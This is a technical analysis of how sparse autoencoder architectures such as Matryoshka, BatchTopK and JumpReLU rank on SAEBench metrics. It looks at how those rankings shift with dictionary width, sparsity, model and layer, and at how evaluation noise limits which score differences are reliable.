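Karvonen and colleagues found that as dictionaries grew from 4k to 65k latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose for every architecture. Absorption got worse for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka. Bussmann and colleagues averaged scores over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, and also found that Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all metrics as they grew, while other designs often deteriorated.

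Ghosh and colleagues' scores for Gemma-2-2B confirm part of this. Each entry below gives the score at 16k latents, then at 65k, with L0 close to 80 throughout.

| Metric | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.985 → 0.987 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.821 → 0.831 | 0.822 → 0.813 | 0.849 → 0.820 |
| 1 minus absorption | 0.907 → 0.750 | 0.865 → 0.729 | 0.993 → 0.980 |
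| SCR | 0.354 → 0.261 | 0.325 → 0.255 | 0.459 → 0.433 |
| TPP | 0.039 → 0.019 | 0.045 → 0.022 | 0.130 → 0.091 |
| RAVEL | 0.573 → 0.584 | 0.572 → 0.582 | 0.560 → 0.607 |

As dictionary width increases, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK grows from 0.086 to 0.230 on absorption and from 0.105 to 0.172 on SCR. Matryoshka's own scores fall slightly on both metrics, but the other architectures' scores fall faster. At an L0 of about 160, Matryoshka's SCR score drops further, from 0.442 to 0.352. SAEBench's claim that Matryoshka's SCR score improves with width therefore looks weaker than the claim that its lead grows.

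The trend in automated interpretability doesn't clearly reappear either. Two of the three architectures score lower at 65k than at 16k, and Matryoshka goes from a clear first place to slightly behind BatchTopK. Their gap at 65k is only 0.011, and rerunning the evaluation could reverse it, since Chanin estimates that two single scores on this metric must differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable.

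The ranking may reverse with dictionary size on RAVEL, where Matryoshka is last of the three at 16k and first at 65k. The gaps are larger than the noise from repeating the evaluation, but scores also vary between training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.009 in RAVEL scores over five training runs of one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B. That makes the 0.013 gap at 16k unconvincing and the 0.023 gap at 65k only suggestive.

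Karvonen and colleagues also found similar trends in much wider dictionaries. They tested Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, at widths from 16k to about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Reconstruction and automated interpretability improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. Because Gemma Scope has only one architecture, these results support the trend for ordinary SAEs but cannot show whether Matryoshka's lead keeps growing beyond 65k.

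### Why wider dictionaries do worse on some metrics

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting explains the decline. A small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation marks, which a larger dictionary may replace with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new latent can be easy to describe, which helps automated interpretability, but no single latent then represents the general concept. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work that doubled an SAE's dictionary size and found that only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

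The nested loss should protect Matryoshka SAEs from splitting as it does from absorption, because extra latents can represent commas while another latent still represents punctuation in general.

A simpler explanation for the fall in SCR might be that the test changes a smaller part of the larger SAE. It zeroes 20 latents whatever the width, which is about 0.12% of a 16k dictionary but only 0.03% of a 65k dictionary.

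To separate the two explanations, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison while zeroing 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents. If too small a budget were the only problem, the wider SAEs should catch up as the budget grows. But they report that the decline persisted across these budgets for non-hierarchical architectures, which counts against the budget explanation.

A gap that remains at large budgets is more consistent with absorption than with clean splitting. Suppose 15 latents carry gender in a 16k SAE and 45 carry it in a 65k SAE. If the split were clean, with all 45 representing only gender, zeroing 50 latents would remove gender from both SAEs and the gap would close. Under absorption, a latent for "nurse" also carries some of the information about gender. Zeroing that latent removes some of the unwanted gender signal, but also information about profession that the classifier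 needs.

The test has weaknesses. ReLU SAEs are not hierarchical, yet one of the paper's plots shows their SCR scores improving from 16k to 65k. Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite, with their ReLU SAEs scoring between 0.21 and 0.28 at 16k and never above 0.19 at 65k. Using the same budget at both widths also means that the experimenter changes a smaller share of the larger dictionary. A more direct check would compare zeroing 5 latents at 16k with zeroing 20 at 65k, which are equal shares and already among SAEBench's budgets.

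The absorption results are stronger evidence for the splitting explanation because the absorption metric doesn't zero a fixed number of latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU still get much worse on it at 65k, so the simpler explanation can't explain the whole pattern.

### Equal data is not equal compute

SAEBench trains SAEs of every width on the same number of tokens. The compute needed per token grows in proportion to dictionary size, so a 65k SAE takes about 16 times as much compute to train as a 4k SAE. The comparison therefore shows the effect of widening the dictionary while keeping the data the same. Someone with a fixed amount of compute would have to train the wider SAE on fewer tokens.

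It is unclear which width this favours. At an L0 of 80, an average latent in a 4k SAE is active almost 10 million times over 500 million tokens, compared with about 600,000 times in a 65k SAE. With so much less data per latent, the wide SAE might improve with more training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger training budgets could be worthwhile for larger dictionaries.

More data doesn't necessarily help on the metrics in question, though. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same 65k BatchTopK design on 50 million tokens as well as 500 million, and at an L0 of 80 the smaller amount gave better scores:

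| BatchTopK SAE | 1 minus absorption | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| 16k, 500M tokens | 0.907 | 0.354 |
| 65k, 50M tokens | 0.883 | 0.339 |
| 65k, 500M tokens | 0.750 | 0.261 |

A 65k SAE would match the 16k SAE's training compute at about 125 million tokens, between the last two rows. Much of the penalty for width might therefore disappear at equal compute. This may be because absorption lowers the training loss, so a longer run gives the SAE more opportunity to learn it. But at an L0 of 160, the 65k SAE already scored well below the 16k SAE on SCR after 50 million tokens (0.243 against 0.328), so equal compute would probably not remove the whole penalty.

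The amount of training also affects comparisons between architectures. With a 65k dictionary and an L0 of 80, Matryoshka leads BatchTopK on absorption by 0.091 after 50 million tokens and by 0.230 after 500 million. A short training run may therefore understate or hide a new architecture's advantage.

### How sparsity changes the order

The ranking of the same architectures can also change as L0 rises. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka was often not superior at L0 values above 200. The clearest change was on sparse probing with one latent, where 65k ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 gave the best scores, even though ReLU comes last on five of the eight metrics.

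Ghosh and colleagues found a similar result on Gemma-2-2B. A 65k ReLU SAE with an L0 of 107 scored 0.776 on sparse probing, and one with an L0 of 378 scored 0.819. Their best 65k Matryoshka SAE scored 0.782, but they trained none with an L0 much above 160, so they did not compare the two designs at a high L0.

Reconstruction rankings also change with L0. Below an L0 of 100, Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences between the architectures on loss recovered. Between 100 and 500, most performed about equally, but P-anneal and ReLU remained behind. A claimed advantage in reconstruction may therefore depend on how sparse the user needs the SAE to be.

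The comparison between JumpReLU and BatchTopK also depends on sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that the two behave alike at low L0 on Gemma-2-2B, but JumpReLU is much better at sparse probing when L0 is high. The paper also measures how similar the directions of an SAE's latents are to each other, treating high similarity as a sign of poorly separated features. This similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The paper suggests that JumpReLU does better at high L0 because it learns a threshold for each latent, which can stay near the right value even when the overall L0 is too high.

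Each architecture may therefore have a different best L0. An L0 of 275 would be close to the best value for JumpReLU but above the best value for BatchTopK. Comparing them there would be a fair test for someone who needs an L0 of 275, but weak evidence that JumpReLU is better in general.

How much a reversal at high L0 matters depends on what the SAE is used for. Someone who wants readable explanations can reasonably ignore results at an L0 of 400. But if the goal is only to find a latent that detects a known concept, the number of other active latents matters less, and a ReLU SAE could do well.

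### A false winner from unmatched L0

A higher L0 improves reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it also generally reduces absorption. If two SAEs differ in both architecture and L0, either could explain a difference in their scores.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether JumpReLU or BatchTopK suffers less from absorption, and has one 65k SAE of each kind from the collection that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. The JumpReLU SAE scores 0.872 and the BatchTopK SAE scores 0.750, where higher is better. JumpReLU seems to win by a wide margin. But the JumpReLU SAE has an L0 of 167 and the BatchTopK SAE has an L0 of 81. Adding the other two SAEs reverses the conclusion:

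| 1 minus absorption | L0 of about 80 | L0 of about 165 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.750 | 0.923 |
| JumpReLU | 0.729 | 0.872 |

BatchTopK is ahead at both L0 levels. The original comparison was between the top left and bottom right cells, so the benefit of a higher L0 hid JumpReLU's disadvantage. The small remaining differences in L0 can't explain BatchTopK's lead, because JumpReLU has the slightly higher L0 in both columns, which should help it.

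If BatchTopK's score changes roughly linearly between its two points, it would match JumpReLU's score of 0.872 at an L0 of about 138, compared with 167 for JumpReLU. Over this range, BatchTopK's score rises by about 0.02 for every 10 additional active latents, so a modest mismatch in L0 can produce a difference that looks like a real improvement.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by training several SAEs of each architecture, plotting the score against L0, and comparing the curves where they overlap. They can name a winner for that range if one curve is higher throughout, but if the curves cross, they need to report which architecture scores higher on each side of the crossing. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing new methods over L0 values from 20 to 200 for this reason. They also warn against using their summary plot of width to compare architectures, because it averages over SAEs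 with different spreads of L0.

Researchers should compare SAEs by their measured L0 rather than their target L0. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with a target L0 of 80 on both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. At dictionary sizes of 16k and 65k, the measured L0 was 80 and 81 on Gemma-2-2B, but 125 and 268 on Pythia-160M. Such gaps may arise because a BatchTopK SAE selects a fixed number of activations per batch during training but uses a fixed threshold afterwards. L0 can also differ between SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty. Their ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B shared a penalty but had an L0 of 84 at 16k and 107 at 65k.

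### Why Matryoshka's SCR lead disappears on Pythia-160M

Karvonen and colleagues found consistent trends in reconstruction between Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. But trends in SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differed substantially between the two models, and Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M.

Their explanation is that the tests rely on the language model representing professions, demographics and spelling well, which a small model may not do. An SAE cannot isolate a concept that is barely present in the activations. Alternatively, the ranking may not transfer to other language models, and Matryoshka's advantage may depend on something particular to Gemma-2-2B.

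Results on a third model help us choose between these explanations. Ghosh and colleagues tested SAEs on layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, which is larger than Gemma-2-2B and comes from a different developer. The table gives their scores for 65k SAEs at the lower of two target L0 values.

| Model (measured L0) | Metric | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (80–83) | SCR | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.433 |
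| Qwen3-8B (86–88) | SCR | 0.180 | 0.206 | 0.372 |
| Pythia-160M (268–322) | SCR | −0.061 | 0.162 | −0.154 |
| Gemma-2-2B (80–83) | 1 minus absorption | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-8B (86–88) | 1 minus absorption | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.974 |
| Pythia-160M (268–322) | 1 minus absorption | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.950 |

Matryoshka's SCR lead is almost as large on Qwen3-8B as on Gemma-2-2B, so it is not specific to one model. But on Pythia-160M, Matryoshka has the lowest score of the three. High L0 values do not fully explain this, because among the 16k SAEs, where L0 was between 118 and 138, Matryoshka still scored −0.187, against 0.204 for JumpReLU.

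A negative SCR score means that zeroing the "gender" latents made the profession classifier less accurate. SCR divides the change in accuracy by the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and one that learned profession directly. Losing 2 percentage points therefore gives a score of −0.1 if the gap is 20 points, but −0.4 if it is 5. If the model represents the concepts weakly, the gap could narrow and turn small losses in accuracy into large negative scores.

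The RAVEL scores also support the explanation based on weak concepts. All the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M with 500 million tokens scored between 0.487 and 0.500. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for making the intended change and 1 for avoiding unintended ones, which averages 0.5. The edits therefore probably had almost no useful effect with any architecture, and RAVEL cannot rank SAEs on this model.

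Matryoshka keeps its lead on absorption for Pythia-160M in the table, although Karvonen and colleagues expect a small model to represent spelling weakly. The metric's design may explain this, because it counts only tokens whose first letter an ordinary classifier can identify from the activations. That leaves out the cases where the model does not represent the letter. SCR has no similar filter, so Matryoshka's advantage seems to transfer better when the test checks that the concept is present.

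SCR may also be an unreliable measure. Chanin found that its agreement with known SAE quality ranged from strong to slightly negative on synthetic models with the same basic design. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, a 16k BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.189 with 5 million training tokens and −0.184 with 500 million, which is hard to read as a steady loss of quality.

The evidence favours Karvonen and colleagues' explanation, but three models are too few to confirm it. Pythia-160M differs from the other two in developer and training data as well as size. Researchers could run the same comparison on larger Pythia models. If Matryoshka's SCR lead appeared as the models got larger, size would be the likely cause; otherwise, the ranking would depend on the model family.

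For a very small model, SCR scores are no reason to prefer a Matryoshka SAE, whichever explanation is correct, though absorption scores might be.

### The default choice of Gemma-2-2B, layer 12

Karvonen and colleagues use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for their main comparisons because they think it represents real-world use better than Pythia-160M does. This is sensible, but it means the main comparisons omit Pythia-160M, the model on which a headline result fails.

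Many later researchers use the same setting. Bussmann and colleagues ran all their large-scale tests of Matryoshka SAEs there, and Chanin used it to test whether SAEBench's metrics can tell SAEs apart. The comparisons of BatchTopK and JumpReLU in *Sparse but Wrong* and the SAEBench results in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* come from the same layer. *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for SAE interpretability, compares 36 SAEs from six architectures, all on this layer with a dictionary size of 65k. It says these SAEs were chosen to make the comparison with SAEBench fair.

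This is an example of the community bias that Dehghani and colleagues describe. Existing SAEs and scores save researchers money and effort, so each new paper that uses the setting gives others more reason to use it. The shared setting makes results easier to compare, but researchers may gradually select architectures that suit one layer of one model.

It is unclear how many papers on new architectures test nowhere else. Some use more models. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) covers GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but its Gemma-2-2B comparison uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents, and the differences between architectures on SAEBench are less clear at that width. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares architectures on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trains several architectures, including Matryoshka,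 on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

Newer SAEs already go beyond the tested settings. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, adds a Matryoshka loss to JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The smallest model is much closer in size to Pythia-160M than to Gemma-2-2B, so its users have particular reason to check that the loss brings the expected benefits.

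The choice of layer has received less attention than the choice of model. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing scores in the Gemma Scope results rose at later layers. Unlearning scores were near zero at the last layer they tested in each model, at every width. Scores therefore depend on the layer, but the results cover only one architecture, so they don't show whether the ranking does too.

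### The smallest grid for a general claim

A claim that one architecture beats another on a given metric needs results that vary width, L0, model and layer. The smallest grid that covers all four has these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The new one and the strongest existing one on that metric |
| Width | 16k and 65k |
| Measured L0 | About 40, 80 and 160 |
| Model and layer | Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, Gemma-2-2B at a later layer, and a middle layer of a larger model from another family |

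Two widths are enough to detect a change in the top-ranked method, but not to establish a trend. Three L0 values give a rough curve for each method over the usual range and could reveal whether the curves cross. The second layer separates the effect of the layer from that of the model. All the SAEs should be trained on the same data, and the researcher should fix the grid before looking at the results.

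The grid has 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues designed their tests to take one to two hours per SAE, so running the full suite on all 36 would take roughly 36 to 72 hours, plus training time and some extra time for the larger model. Existing SAEBench SAEs could supply some of the baselines.

The results form six pairs of curves, one for each combination of width and model layer. If two architectures were equally good and the pairs were independent, one architecture would lead in all six about 3% of the time by chance. The pairs are not fully independent, so this figure is only a guide. Close results would need repeated training runs. A consistent lead would support a general claim for L0 values between 40 and 160 in models of roughly this size. If the new architecture lost in one of the six pairs, the claim would have to include that exception. A claim about very small models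 would need 12 more SAEs, and a claim about L0 values above 200 would need at least one more point on every curve.

Ghosh and colleagues already found that Matryoshka leads on SCR in part of this grid. It beat the other three architectures at L0 values near 80 and 160, at both widths on Gemma-2-2B and at the 65k width on Qwen3-8B. The main gaps are a second layer of Gemma-2-2B, the smaller width on Qwen3-8B, and an L0 near 40 on any model other than Gemma-2-2B.

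## Telling a real difference from noise in SAE scores

A new SAE can score higher than an old one because it is better or because of chance. Most SAEBench tests include random steps, so evaluating one SAE twice gives two slightly different scores. The spread of those scores is the reseed noise. Training is also random, so two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same text from different seeds, score differently too. That spread is the training noise. To support a claim about an architecture, a score difference has to exceed both.

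Chanin measured both for six tests: sparse probing, its sae-probes variant, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and automated interpretability. The audit omits unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which Chanin treats as a test for one defect rather than a general measure of quality.

### Evaluating one SAE five times

Chanin took a JumpReLU SAE with 65k latents from Gemma Scope, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran each test on it five times with different seeds. The SAE never changed, so every difference between the five scores is noise. The last column shows how large the difference between two SAEs' scores must be to be reliable when each SAE is evaluated once.

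| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
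| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP with 50 latents is the most worrying row because the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. With 20 latents, the mean is 0.045 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so even an SAE that scored zero would not be reliably worse.

RAVEL's score averages two parts, one for making the intended change and one for avoiding unintended ones. Across seeds, the parts have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average has one of only 0.001. The parts must therefore move in opposite directions, so a run with stronger edits also has more side effects. A researcher who reports only the success of the intended change needs a gap of 0.075, instead of 0.004, to tell a real difference from noise.

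Karvonen and colleagues list reproducibility among SAEBench's requirements and say that every metric must be deterministic. Fixing the seed gives everyone who repeats the evaluation the same result, but that result may still be too high or too low by chance.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a researcher evaluates two equally good SAEs once each, and each score has a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the difference is 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 σ. If the researcher knew σ exactly, 95% of differences would fall within 1.96 × √2 σ, or about 2.77σ, of zero.

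Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs. The true σ could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times s. Student's t-distribution allows for this uncertainty, and with five runs (four degrees of freedom) it replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes at k = 5, this gives 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008.

Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. With S evaluations of each SAE, the threshold becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.3s for three evaluations of each SAE and 1.5s for five. Chanin's paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which appear to omit the factor of √2, so anyone who uses those figures will accept differences that are too small.

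Chanin repeated the test on three other SAEs, from Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and says the standard deviations vary by up to about a factor of two, but for some settings they vary much more. TPP with 20 latents had a standard deviation of 0.016 on the main SAE and 0.001 on the GPT-2 one, while SCR with 500 latents ranged from 0.007 on Llama to 0.060 on GPT-2. The thresholds in the table are a reasonable guide for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, but researchers working with another model should measure their own.

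A 95% threshold also gives a false difference in, on average, one of every 20 comparisons between equally good architectures. A researcher who tested all 21 pairs of SAEBench's seven architectures on one metric should therefore expect about one false difference even if all seven were equally good.

### Checking published gaps

Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical SAEs (Matryoshka SAEs, in SAEBench) lead on SCR and absorption by 30–40%. Chanin's main SAE scored 0.263 on SCR with 20 latents, SAEBench's headline setting. Thirty percent of that score is 0.079, well over twice the smallest reliable difference of about 0.03.

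Ghosh and colleagues published exact scores for Gemma-2-2B, which allow a closer check. The table uses the scores of their SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 near 80, on the assumption that they zeroed 20 latents for SCR and TPP.

| Metric | Matryoshka minus BatchTopK | JumpReLU minus BatchTopK | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.172 | −0.006 | about 0.03 |
| TPP | +0.072 | +0.003 | about 0.06 |
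| RAVEL | +0.023 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | −0.011 | −0.018 | 0.016 |

Matryoshka's lead on SCR is more than five times the threshold, too large for reseed noise to explain. Its lead on TPP barely exceeds the threshold. JumpReLU and BatchTopK are indistinguishable on three of the four metrics and barely distinguishable on the fourth.

These thresholds do not cover training noise. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports a standard deviation of 0.009 between training runs, which gives a threshold of 0.035 by the same formula. Matryoshka's lead of 0.023 on RAVEL exceeds the earlier threshold of 0.004 but not this one, so it could come from one lucky training run.

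The audit gives no threshold for absorption, the metric on which Matryoshka's lead is largest. But Bussmann and colleagues found a roughly tenfold gap, which is too large to come from noise of the size seen on other metrics.

### Scores that fall during training

A metric can produce the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. One way to check for this is to track the score during training, since an SAE trained on more data should usually be better.

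Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each with about 33,000 latents, for 1.5 billion tokens. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with target L0 values of 50 and 100. Reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score improved during training, but SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell for all four SAEs. The table shows the change in score per billion tokens for the two SAEs with an L0 of 50.

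| Latents zeroed | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, BatchTopK | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR, Matryoshka | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |
| TPP, BatchTopK | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, Matryoshka | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |

Chanin concludes that both metrics are faulty and recommends that researchers stop using them. The argument assumes that training makes an SAE better at what the metric is meant to capture. Absorption may be an exception because it can get worse with more training, as it did in the 65k BatchTopK SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared.

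If absorption caused the fall in SCR, scores should fall for BatchTopK but not for Matryoshka, which resists absorption. The SCR results with 10 and 20 latents fit this prediction. At those settings, a falling score could mean that the SAE is actually getting worse at separating concepts.

The explanation fails at 500 latents, where Matryoshka's SCR score falls faster than BatchTopK's. The case against SCR and TPP is therefore much stronger at large numbers of latents than at 20, the number SAEBench uses for its headline scores. However, Chanin's tests on synthetic data raise further doubts about both metrics.

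Karvonen and colleagues had also tracked scores during training, using TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16k latents. Many metrics reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and then improved slowly. The runs stopped at 500 million tokens, a third as long as Chanin's, so a slow decline had less time to appear.

Chanin used the same four SAEs to measure how clearly each metric separates different designs. He divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by how much each score fluctuated randomly between checkpoints. A ratio of 1 means the SAEs differ from one another no more than a single SAE's score fluctuates. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, the basic measure of reconstruction. It was 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

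RAVEL's ratio is modest even though its reseed noise is tiny, so a repeatable score does not guarantee a useful one. SCR with 20 or fewer latents had a higher ratio, 3.5 to 3.9, so it separates the four SAEs fairly consistently, though not necessarily in the right order.

### Training each design three times

Researchers more often compare small changes to one design than whole architectures. Chanin tested this case with four variants of a Matryoshka SAE. Each variant drew new sizes for its nested dictionaries at every training step, and the variants differed only in whether they drew one, two, three or four sizes. Chanin trained each variant on 300 million tokens with three seeds, for a total of 12 runs, and used nine checkpoints from each run.

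For each of 34 scores, he split the variance into three parts: differences between the variants' averages, differences between seeds of the same variant, and changes between checkpoints within a run. A score is useful for choosing a variant only if differences between variants account for a good share of its variance. In simulations of pure noise, that share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

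| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 20 latents | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, 20 latents | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Only seven of the 34 scores passed 20%. Four were basic measures such as mean squared error and the fraction of latents in use. The other three were RAVEL, sae-probes at k = 1, and sae-probes at k = 5.

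Exactly which metrics pass depends on the test. Chanin's simulation treated all checkpoints as independent, but the nine checkpoints from one run share a seed. One can instead average each run's checkpoints and compare the variance between variants with the variance between seeds. With three seeds for each of four variants, three times the ratio of those variances must exceed about 4.1 for 95% confidence. The published shares put that product at roughly 8 for sae-probes at k = 5, 4.4 for automated interpretability, 2.9 for RAVEL, 0.7 for SCR with 20 latents and 0.2 for sparse probing with one. By this test, RAVEL no longer passes and automated interpretability is borderline, but sae-probes still passes and SCR still fails.

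For sparse probing with one latent and SCR with 20 latents, about 70% of the variance in scores comes from the training seed. To compare SAEs more reliably on these metrics, a researcher would have to train more of them, since evaluating the same SAE again would do little to help.

On nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds, so researchers who trained each variant only once could have reported any of three winners. These scores included SCR with 10 latents, TPP with 10 or 20 latents, and sparse probing with one latent.

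Chanin acknowledges that chance alone could produce this result. If winners were random, the three seeds would have three different winners on about 13 of the 34 scores (38%). But all three seeds would have the same winner on only about two scores, and they actually did on nine, more than half of which are basic measures of the SAE's reconstruction. So the variants do differ somewhat, but most SAEBench scores are poor at detecting the difference.

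### Why coarse rankings are safer than fine ones

Chanin also used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well different metrics agree about the same SAEs. The average correlation between pairs of metrics was +0.44 for the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and +0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. Among the variants, sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, so two settings of the same test tended to give opposite rankings.

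Noise can explain much of this drop. Suppose two SAEs truly differ by 0.006 on SCR, the gap between JumpReLU and BatchTopK above, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.008. A single evaluation of each would rank the worse SAE higher about 30% of the time. Suppose a second metric measures the same quality and is just as noisy. Both metrics would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they would agree on only 58% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance. If the true difference were 0.172, both would be right almost every time.

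Rankings of very different SAEs are safer because the gaps between their scores are large compared with the noise. In SAEBench, Matryoshka leads on SCR by a large gap, but the gap between JumpReLU and BatchTopK on the same metric is small enough that a reader should treat them as tied. Such ties are often acceptable to someone choosing between published architectures. They are a bigger problem for someone trying to improve an architecture, since progress usually comes from small changes that most of these metrics cannot reliably detect.

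A correlation of +0.44 is still far from perfect agreement. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement when SAEs differ this much, and the metrics probably do measure different things. The correlation may even overstate how much the metrics agree about architecture, because two of the four SAEs had twice the L0 of the others, and metrics that both depend on L0 would agree for that reason alone.

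The evidence on training is also narrow. All 16 SAEs came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The four used to compare architectures had one training seed each, and three seeds per variant is the minimum for separating the sources of variance, so the shares in the table are rough.

### Automated interpretability with a different pipeline

Automated interpretability looks like one of SAEBench's more dependable metrics, with a reseed standard deviation of 0.004. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that choices about how to run the evaluation affected this kind of score more than the SAE's architecture did.

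They compared four scores, all of which start from a language model's written description of a latent:

- Simulation: a second model uses the description to predict how strongly the latent activates, and the score is the correlation with its real activations.
- Detection: the second model decides which passages activate the latent. This is the closest to SAEBench's test.
- Fuzzing: the second model judges whether highlighted words are the ones that activate the latent.
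- Purity: the score is high if the latent's strongest activations are on passages that fit the description.

They varied four parts of the pipeline: the collection of text (four options), the random draw of example passages (five), the model that writes the description (two) and the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases). They also compared three SAE architectures (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU). They used SAEs from SAEBench for Pythia-160M and trained their own for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. They aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment.

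The table shows how much of the variance they attributed to each source, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| Score | Text collection | Draw | Describing model | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% / 39% | 50% / 47% | 5% / 5% | 4% / 5% | 2% / 3% |
| Detection | 60% / 46% | 20% / 17% | 11% / 9% | 8% / 13% | 1% / 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48% / 29% | 11% / 8% | 11% / 6% | 29% / 57% | 0% / 0% |
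| Purity | 24% / 23% | 63% / 62% | 7% / 9% | 7% / 5% | 0% / 1% |

Which architecture looked better also depended on the score. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had the lowest average simulation score (0.602, against 0.682 for BatchTopK and 0.756 for ReLU) but the highest average detection score (0.678, against 0.657 for BatchTopK and 0.658 for ReLU). A researcher who used only one of these scores could have concluded that Matryoshka was either the least or the most interpretable of the three.

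On Apertus-8B, both comparisons between Matryoshka and BatchTopK went the other way. This second reversal is weaker evidence because the SAEs were poorly matched. The Matryoshka SAE had fewer latents than the BatchTopK SAE and was trained for more than twice as many steps. The ReLU SAE's reported sparsity implies about 4,000 active latents per token, compared with 160 for the other two.

The variance shares probably exaggerate how little architecture matters. The researchers could follow the same latent from one text collection to another, so the share for text collection can include changes in individual latents' scores, even when those changes went in different directions. They could not match latents across architectures, so the share for architecture includes only differences in the averages. For detection on Pythia-160M, the averages differed by up to 0.033 between text collections and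 0.021 between architectures. These differences are much closer in size than the variance shares of 60% and 1%.

### How unreliable latents can have a reliable average

The two studies are easier to reconcile when we compare what they measured. Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 is for an average over 1,000 latents. If each latent's score varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.13, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.13/√1000, or about 0.004. Individual scores can therefore be very noisy while the SAE's overall score barely changes.

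Detection scores can support a comparison of two SAEs' averages even when they are useless for picking out an SAE's most interpretable latents. In van der Ben and colleagues' results, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 over five draws on Pythia-160M, but stable differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variance in individual scores. On Apertus-8B, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another no more than chance would predict.

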